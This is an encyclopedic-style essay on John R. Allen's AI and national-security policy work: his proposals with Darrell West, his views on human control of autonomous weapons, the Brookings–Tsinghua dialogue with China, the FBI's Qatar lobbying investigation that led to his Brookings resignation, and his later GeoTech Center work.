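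Two years later, in *Turning Point* (2020), West and Allen had become more open to scrutiny of how algorithms work. They wanted independent auditors to check algorithms for bias. They also wanted formal impact assessments and records that would let investigators reconstruct why a system had caused harm, according to a review published by the Cato Institute. Some of their rules would apply to every industry and others only to particular ones. They asked lawmakers to reconsider the legal immunity of online platforms and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science until 1995. They also proposed a national research cloud to give academics the computing power they lacked.

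One proposal reflected an outdated understanding of the technology. According to Brookings' *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020), the two men suggested in a podcast interview with Lawfare, a national security publication, that programmers annotate their code at each major decision point to record what data it used and why. This would work for a program written as a series of explicit rules. A machine-learning system's decisions come from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, so there may be no line of code to annotate. Records of the data, tests and outputs are still useful, but they do not explain a decision in the way the two men hoped.

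Reviewers admired the book's breadth more than its depth. The Cato Institute's reviewer called it well researched, but said that West and Allen did not discuss the technology companies' economic and political power, and asked whether corporate ethics boards would have any real authority over executives. In a 2023 review in Science & Technology Studies, Robles and Mallinson found the recommendations specific but limited. They wrote that West and Allen wanted to balance innovation with regulation but did not say how. Robles and Mallinson also wanted much more on criminal justice. The gap is strange because the 2018 paper had described a Chicago program that scored 400,000 people on their risk of committing violence, and West had said on the podcast that criminal justice was the worst example of unethical AI he had seen.

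West and Allen offer little to a government deciding whether a company should release a powerful general-purpose AI model, which now looks like a larger omission than any that the two reviews raised. They thought of AI as a collection of special-purpose tools whose dangers varied by industry. In the podcast, Allen called fears of a malevolent machine "vastly overblown" and said such a machine was generations away. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that the company would not release it to the public. West and Allen's call to penalize malicious uses covers only part of the problem such a model poses.

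### What Washington did with the recommendations

Congress took up two of the main proposals in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The act created an advisory committee and a task force to plan a shared computing service for researchers. The committee first met in May 2022. Four years earlier, West and Allen had warned that waiting nearly two years for such a committee's advice would be too long. The task force reported in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot version of the service a year later.

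West and Allen have a stronger claim to having been right about these measures than to having caused them. The bill for an advisory committee was already in Congress when they endorsed it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who wrote a blurb for *Turning Point*, was already campaigning with Stanford colleagues for a research cloud.

The federal government also moved toward their later position on oversight, at least for its own agencies. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to assess the impact of their riskier AI systems. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025 but kept impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. Neither set of rules applied to private companies in general.

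The proposals on privacy and bias did much worse. Bills for a national privacy law failed in 2022 and 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, under which a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms one group, even unintentionally. Unrepresentative data usually causes this kind of unintended harm, so the order weakened the federal law best suited to the problem West and Allen had described.

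### Limiting what weapons may decide

At Princeton on 2 October 2019, Allen explained what he and West had left out about human oversight of weapons. He told his host, the computer scientist Edward Felten, that it was "way too easy" to kill innocent people through the sloppy adoption of lethal technology. According to Princeton Engineering, the three legal judgments that he thought no machine could yet make (necessity, distinction between targets and bystanders, and proportionality) continue after an attack starts. A commander may have to abort if the target's identity becomes unclear, or decide after the first strike that a second would serve no purpose.

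Allen said a person could be either "in the loop", actively deciding whether each attack goes ahead, or "on the loop", watching the system and intervening if it goes wrong. He said the real issue was the level of human control, and did not insist on having a person in the loop. He praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which does not prohibit them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves the military to work out what is appropriate.

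Allen also said that a treaty might ban the technology completely or permit only certain uses of it. When a student asked whether weapons treaties should cover predictive algorithms, Allen said they should, but added, "It's not binary." Governments might allow an algorithm for some purposes and forbid it for others. He expected some countries to break any agreement, but thought a coalition of democracies led by the United States could put enough pressure on them to limit the damage.

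In the podcast, Allen imagined a "firewall" between the application of combat power and everything else an army does. On the noncombat side, for example, an aircraft could diagnose a fault in flight and have the parts and the right pages of the manual waiting when it landed. Similar pattern-recognition methods can find a failing engine or a target, which is a good reason to regulate uses instead of algorithms. A ban on the methods would block useful applications and be easy to evade. But because the methods are similar, a limit on uses is hard to check. An inspector who can count missiles cannot easily tell whether a drone's software will wait for a person's approval once a war has started.

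It is less clear whether Allen objected to autonomous killing in principle. At a book event in August 2020, he called it an ethical problem and said that the United States had not decided whether to give an algorithm the final decision to kill. But he also said that a human must take part "until we do" have an algorithm that can make the three legal judgments, according to Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). That suggests he might accept autonomous weapons if they became good enough, whereas someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill would reject them however accurate they were.

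### Speed and restraint

In the same answer at the book event, Allen said that "speed in warfare is the key" and that many opponents would not bother to keep a person involved. His wish for a human decision at the most important moment seems to contradict the hyperwar articles, in which he and Husain had argued that human decisions slow an army down and that the slower side loses.

His answer, which he gave most clearly in the podcast, was to speed up everything around that decision. AI would gather and sort the intelligence and offer the commander a few workable courses of action. The military would pick out suitable officers early in their careers and train them to choose quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting and analyzing information takes an hour and the commander's decision takes five minutes. If AI cuts the first part to one minute, the whole cycle falls from 65 minutes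 to six. The army would gain nearly all the available speed while a person kept control of the decision.

Once the next improvement cuts the machine's share to a minute, the commander accounts for almost all the remaining delay, and an enemy who removes the commander can act six times as fast. Training might reduce the commander's five minutes to one, but at some point the officer is approving recommendations without understanding them. Allen's two positions were therefore compatible with the technology of 2020, but become less so as the technology improves. He could hold both only if the other side also kept people in its decisions, so an understanding with China was valuable even to someone whose first concern was winning.

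### The talks with Tsinghua

The participants first met for a day in Beijing in October 2019, the same month as the Princeton talk. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University organized the track-two dialogue with two philanthropic bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials that do not bind their governments. The participants met again for a day in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, for a day online in October 2020. They kept the discussions confidential until December, when Allen and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua center, published a pair of essays in the magazine Noema.

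According to Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, the talks covered four subjects:

- **Off-limits targets:** whether AI-enabled weapons need new restrictions on what they may attack, or "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them.
- **Proportionality and human oversight:** how to keep such weapons from escalating a conflict that neither government wants.
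- **Off-limits data:** what data militaries may use to train the weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, which could make a system mistake civilians for soldiers.
- **International norms:** what part the two countries should play in developing them.

The two sides agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially on distinction and proportionality, and that developers and operators should be trained to ensure this and held responsible for it. They also agreed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue. Both worried that machine-learning systems fail in unexpected ways, and wanted more testing and more research on systems that can explain their outputs.

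These are modest results for three days of discussion spread over a year. The two sides did not publish a list of forbidden targets or any agreed limit on data. "Appropriate" oversight could mean a person approving every shot or a person watching a screen, so both delegations could affirm it without agreeing on much. Still, Allen had been saying that America's opponents did not worry about human control, most recently at the August book event, between the second and third meetings. The well-connected Chinese experts in these talks did worry about it, or at least were willing to say so in public. Allen cautioned that they did not necessarily speak for their government.

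Fu wrote that some experts wanted to ban weapons that identify and kill people on their own, but that a global consensus would be hard to reach and the military use of AI was "all but inevitable". She preferred to apply existing international law. Allen's essay does not discuss a total ban, though his interest in limited norms and confidence-building measures suggests a similar preference.

She also made more concrete proposals. The Chinese side suggested grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that governments could decide how much human involvement each level needs. Fu wanted standards for how militaries collect and label training data. Her call for countries to prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk" needed more work because, taken literally, it would rule out every such system in existence. Part of her essay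 was ordinary diplomacy, presenting proposals by Xi Jinping and his foreign minister as evidence of China's good intentions.

Allen wrote more about timing. Governments had started to debate rules for cyberattacks only after the world had built its networks and hackers had exploited them. Most AI weapons were still immature in 2020, and he argued that militaries would be much less willing to give up a capability once they had paid for it and planned around it. This is the best argument in either essay, and the spread of autonomous drones in Ukraine has since borne it out. But neither author explained how one country could check that the other was keeping its promises. A year later, in the talk with Husain, Allen again argued for making decisions faster than an opponent, which made the problem harder because it gives China a reason to automate its own decisions.

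### What the two governments have agreed

Allen complained in 2020 that Washington and Beijing had no sustained official dialogue on AI and national security. The two governments held a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but it went badly. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made parallel declarations rather than a formal agreement, and each country would probably have followed the policy anyway.

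Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors. The Tsinghua participants had also worried about nonstate actors getting AI weapons, but such a protocol would not settle how much control people must keep over a government's own weapons. Writing for Brookings that July, MacCarthy and Schonander advised the governments to keep the talks modest. They wanted technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and preventing misuse, and thought the two sides should not aim even for shared norms, which Allen had hoped for. They did not credit the Tsinghua dialogue with any role in the official talks.

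They also warned that the mismatch in Geneva could happen again. It was rumored that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body. They urged Washington to match any such delegate with senior officials of its own, and to also send technical experts.

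## The Qatar investigation, the resignation and work since 2022

In June 2017, five months before Allen became president of Brookings, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Arab governments blockaded Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorist groups. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who try to influence American policy for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department. This duty can apply without a contract or payment, according to *Court Records Reveal Investigation into Retired General's Undisclosed Political Advocacy for Qatar* (Capeloto, 2022).

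Federal agents later investigated whether Allen had done unregistered work for Qatar during that crisis. Most of the public evidence comes from a 77-page search warrant application, which includes an affidavit by FBI agent Babak Adib. A judge reads such an affidavit without hearing from the person under investigation and decides only whether there is probable cause to search. No court has tested Adib's allegations against Allen.

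### The trip to Doha

The FBI alleged that Imaad Zuberi, a California businessman and political donor, saw the blockade as a chance to sell lobbying services. "If we can do this, we will own half of Qatar," he wrote to Richard Olson, a former US ambassador to the Emirates and Pakistan, according to Middle East Eye's *FBI investigates former US general over alleged Qatar lobbying role*. Olson then brought in Allen, who was a senior fellow at Brookings.

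Zuberi later gave another explanation in a sealed appeal, people familiar with the filing told Mother Jones. He claimed that he had been seeking a contract to modernize Qatar's military and hoped to recruit retired American officers as consultants. He met Allen for that purpose days before the trip but did not hire him. If this is true, the first conversation was about consulting rather than lobbying, though Zuberi had good reason to prefer that version.

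On 8 June Allen e-mailed Olson and Zuberi that he could fly to Doha the next day. He said he had to submit any new employment arrangement to Brookings and several companies for legal review, and did not have time to do so before leaving. He suggested treating the weekend as "a speaking engagement" at his standard rate and working out a longer-term relationship during the trip, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Feds accuse Brookings president Gen. Allen of illegally lobbying for Qatar* (2022). The FBI put the rate at $20,000 and noted that he was not giving a speech.

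The e-mail is ambiguous. Allen wrote that he would take the longer arrangement to his own attorney and the companies afterwards, which suggests he did not mean to hide it from them. But calling the visit a speaking engagement would have let the first payment go ahead without the review.

That same day H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, spoke at a forum that Brookings moderated. Allen later wrote in an e-mail that he had told McMaster before the forum that he had long been close to the Qataris and had their leaders' trust. On 9 June he wrote to McMaster from his Brookings account that the Qataris were "asking for some help". They wanted the White House or the State Department to call on all sides to "act with restraint".

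Secretary of State Rex Tillerson soon urged Qatar's neighbors to ease the blockade and avoid escalation. The FBI credited Allen with helping to change the American position, according to Michigan Public's *FBI seizes retired general's data related to Qatar lobbying*. The timing alone doesn't prove that, since the United States had a large air base at Al Udeid, in Qatar, and its diplomats had their own reasons to want the dispute calmed. Allen allegedly concealed from McMaster that others had enlisted him for the work, that he expected payment, and that he was pursuing business with the Qatari government, though he did not conceal that the request came from Qatar.

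In Doha, Allen and Olson met the emir and his foreign and defense ministers. Olson's notes from 10 June are the main evidence of what Allen told them. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *'Incriminating': FBI Investigates Brookings Chief Over Qatar Ties*, the notes record Allen advising the Qataris to "own the narrative" in the United States, to reach Trump through McMaster, and to use Al Udeid as "leverage". He also allegedly recommended the "full spectrum" of information operations, "black and white", military terms for operations that disguise their source and those that acknowledge it. Qatar has denied accusations that it hacked and leaked its rivals' e-mails during the crisis.

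After the trip, Allen and Olson met members of Congress, particularly supporters of a House resolution that linked Qatar to terrorist financing. One of them, Representative Ted Lieu of California, told investigators that he did not remember exactly what Allen said but had the impression that Allen had come to support the Qatari position. According to Capeloto, Allen acknowledged in an interview cited in the affidavit that he had conveyed Qatar's position to several members.

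Allen denied ever having been Qatar's agent and said he wanted to prevent a war in the Gulf that would endanger American troops. That fear was reasonable, and a call for restraint served American interests as well as Qatar's. But the question under FARA is whether he was working for a foreign government, and people can do that while believing it helps their own country. The alleged advice about Al Udeid is also hard to reconcile with his account, since it meant using the troops' base to put pressure on Washington. Olson's brief notes do not show whether or how Allen qualified that advice.

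### The fee and the business deal

Financial records confirm that Zuberi paid for Allen's first-class flights. The Free Beacon reported that Allen also received the $20,000, but the Associated Press (AP) report carried by Michigan Public found no indication in the affidavit that anybody had paid it. Two law firms that analyzed the affidavit reached the same conclusion. Allen's spokesman, Beau Phillips, said that Allen "received no fee for his efforts". On balance, the evidence suggests that Allen asked for a fee but did not receive one.

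The possible business income was much larger. Adib alleged that, while lobbying for Qatar, Allen pursued at least one multimillion-dollar deal with its government for a company on whose board he sat. The Free Beacon named the company, but the name remains unconfirmed because no other source, including the AP, gives it and Allen's e-mail of 8 June mentions obligations to several companies.

The New York Times identified one business connection in the court papers, according to i24NEWS's *Former US general with Israeli links probed for Qatar ties*. Fifth Dimension, an Israeli maker of intelligence-gathering technology, had reportedly agreed to pay Allen $10,000 a month plus 1.5 percent of any new business he brought in. He took credit for persuading Qatar to sign a $72 million contract with the firm. At that rate, his commission would have been about $1.1 million. The i24NEWS report does not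 mention a seat on Fifth Dimension's board, so this may not be the deal Adib described.

Helping a company sell to Qatar is usually legal and is different from lobbying Washington for Qatar. The deals mattered to investigators because they gave Allen a reason to keep Qatar's leaders grateful, whether or not Zuberi paid him. They also mattered because, if the FBI was right that Allen failed to disclose them, the American officials he advised did not know about them.

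### From the affidavit to the resignation

A grand jury subpoenaed Allen's records in June 2020. That August he gave investigators what Adib called "a false version of events". The FBI also alleged that he had failed to produce e-mails it already had from other people, including the one about the speaking engagement, according to JURIST's *FBI investigates retired US General John R. Allen for undisclosed Qatar lobbying*. In April 2022 agents obtained a warrant for his iCloud account.

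The application should have remained confidential, but somebody apparently filed it publicly by mistake. It disappeared from the court's docket on 7 June 2022, after AP reporters asked the authorities about it, but a nonprofit legal research site already had a copy of the affidavit. Phillips said Allen had voluntarily cooperated with the investigation. In a fuller statement, Allen's side called the affidavit "factually inaccurate, incomplete, and misleading", according to Aitken in *Retired Gen. Allen pushes back on allegations that he lobbied for Qatar*.

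Brookings put Allen on leave on 8 June and made its executive vice president, Ted Gayer, acting president. Two days later Brookings (2022) announced that it was not the subject of the investigation, which it said concerned "a personal trip" that Allen took before he became president. Nobody alleged that any colleague had taken part. Calling the trip "personal" was generous, because Allen was already on the staff and had used his Brookings e-mail account to pass on Qatar's request. Brookings's rules also barred its scholars, not only its president, from lobbying or doing work that required registration under FARA.

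Qatar's past donations to Brookings made the episode more damaging. The country had given a $14.8 million grant for a center in Doha and other work, and it was among the institution's largest donors in 2017. A former visiting fellow in Doha said he was told in his job interview not to criticize the Qatari government. But in early 2019, under Allen, Brookings decided to stop renewing Qatari funding and to close the Doha center. This is some evidence against the suspicion that he ran the institution for Qatar's benefit, although the decision was not necessarily aimed at Qatar, since Brookings was closing all its foreign centers at the time.

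On 10 June Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published her letter asking the secretaries of state and defense for information about the allegations. Retired officers need both departments' approval before they take paid work for a foreign government. Allen resigned on 12 June from the post, which had paid him more than $1 million a year. According to Suderman and Mustian (2022), in *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar*, he wrote that he was leaving with a "heavy heart" and that it was "best for all concerned in this moment", but did not directly explain why. Brookings thanked him for leading it through the pandemic and has not said whether he broke its rules.

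### What closing the case settled

On 30 January 2023 Allen's lawyer, David Schertler, announced that the Justice Department had closed the investigation and would bring no charges under FARA "or any other law" over the 2017 trip or "the government's investigation of those events" (Mallonee, 2023, *Justice Department closes foreign lobbying investigation into retired Marine general*). The decision therefore covered the alleged false statements and withheld e-mails as well as the lobbying. The department declined to comment, but a law enforcement official confirmed the decision anonymously (Suderman and Mustian, 2023, *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says*).

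Allen was never charged, and the law presumes him innocent. The decision to drop the case is not an acquittal, however, and does not show that Adib's allegations were false. Federal prosecutors are supposed to charge people only when they expect to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt with admissible evidence. That standard is much higher than the probable cause needed for a search, so a judge could properly approve the warrant and prosecutors could properly drop the case nine months later.

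The department gave no reasons, but the case had visible weaknesses. One was that Adib did not allege that Allen had signed a contract with Qatar, so the government was relying on the theory that a foreign official's request can be enough to make someone an agent. Morrison Foerster's *Court Documents and Retroactive Registration Show Continued Focus on Expansive FARA Enforcement* notes that the few courts to consider the question have been wary of how far "request" might reach. Read broadly, the word could cover a think-tank scholar who hears a foreign minister's worries over lunch and passes them on to a friend at the White House. The paper also argues that Allen's request for a fee and his free flights made the case against him stronger than one based on a foreign official's request alone.

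The department had also lost two related cases while it was considering Allen's. In October 2022 a judge dismissed its suit to make the casino developer Steve Wynn register under FARA, and in November a jury acquitted Thomas Barrack, a Trump associate charged under a different law with acting as an agent of the Emirates.

The witnesses were another problem. According to the Free Beacon, Olson had begun cooperating in August 2020 expressly to help prosecutors charge Allen. But he had also admitted to filing a false ethics form and had deleted relevant e-mails, and Zuberi had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. A defense lawyer would have used this to attack their credibility. Doubts about FARA and the witnesses do not fully explain why prosecutors also dropped the allegations about Allen's own statements and documents, which they could have charged separately. Prosecutors may have found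 the evidence weaker than Adib did, or the agents may have found something in the iCloud account that helped Allen.

Schertler called it "deeply unfortunate" that the release of confidential information had wrongly damaged Allen's reputation and livelihood. The complaint had some merit, because the public read the government's accusations in detail and Allen never got a trial at which to answer them. But Brookings did not need proof of a crime to decide whether its president had met its standards, and some of the details that reflect badly on Allen, such as the proposal to bill the trip as a speaking engagement, come from his own e-mails.

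### How the other cases ended

Olson pleaded guilty in June 2022 to making a false writing and to illegally advising a foreign government. In September 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a fine of $93,350, according to the Justice Department's *Former Ambassador and U.S. Special Representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan*. Part of the advice concerned the blockade. Olson broke a rule that bars senior officials from such work for one year after leaving government, and he had left in November 2016. Allen had left a year earlier, so his one-year ban had ended by June 2017, and Olson's plea is not indirect proof against him.

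Zuberi's convictions prove even less about Allen. He pleaded guilty to obstruction and, according to The Week's *Trump commutes sentence of former political fundraiser* (2025), to tax evasion, campaign finance violations and failing to register as a foreign agent. The foreign-agent charge concerned work for Sri Lanka. He was sentenced to 12 years in prison in 2021. In May 2025, Trump's *Executive Grant of Clemency* reduced the sentence to time served and canceled any further fines, restitution or probation. This kind of commutation leaves the convictions in place.

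### Technology work after Brookings

Allen returned to public work within months of the investigation's closure. In April 2023 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a large research center that works mostly for the military and other government agencies, made him a senior fellow in national security and technology. In July 2024 he joined the board of the GLOBSEC US Foundation, the American arm of the Bratislava think tank for which he led a NATO review in 2017.

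His main project there is directing the GeoTech Center, which aims to help Europe develop and adopt important technologies faster and to bring European and American policy closer together. The center works on software for national security, digital technologies for democracies, and the infrastructure that both depend on. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised it $3 million over three years in September 2024, according to the GLOBSEC US Foundation.

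Allen is also a strategic adviser and advisory council member at Microsoft, which pays for much of his center's work. The foundation had mentioned the advisory role when he joined its board, and his GLOBSEC US Foundation biography includes it. The announcement of Microsoft's gift did not mention the role, although it quoted him as saying that the center shared the company's mission and values.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in the subject because it sells cloud computing and AI to European governments and businesses. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *About GLOBSEC GeoTech Center* argues that Europe's influence will depend as much on its ability to build and use technology as on its efforts to regulate it. Allen already held a similar view in 2018, when he and Darrell West criticized Europe's data protection rules, so Microsoft's money need not have changed his mind. The funding does raise the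 question of which subjects the center leaves out. The center planned to recruit other partners, which would make it less dependent on Microsoft.

By October 2026 the center had held meetings on semiconductors, critical minerals, drone warfare, the digitalization of defense and infrastructure protection, according to the GLOBSEC US Foundation. Judging by their titles, none was mainly about how much control people should keep over weapons, a central topic in Allen's talks with Tsinghua.

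### What he has said about AI and war

Allen's statements from these years are mostly short. When he took over the center in 2024, he said that countries that organize their economies and societies around technological progress would have a long-term advantage. He wanted that progress to happen "responsibly, rapidly, and with transatlantic unity", but did not say which of these aims should take priority when acting responsibly means going more slowly. His 2025 remarks on Ukraine were more specific about AI in combat, but he discussed what the technology could do and not where to limit it.

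According to the show notes for the March 2026 episode of Summation, Allen discussed how China's "one-child military" might be an underappreciated deterrent to an invasion of Taiwan. The notes do not include his reasoning, but the usual argument is that many Chinese soldiers are only children, so heavy casualties would be especially painful for families and politically dangerous for the government.

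That argument fits poorly with Allen and Amir Husain's 2018 forecast that machines would replace many soldiers. If they were right, a shortage of young people would restrain Beijing less as it built more drones and uncrewed ships, and least in the kind of war Allen has spent a decade predicting. The shortage may still deter an invasion of Taiwan for some time, because Beijing would need large numbers of troops to cross the strait and hold the island.
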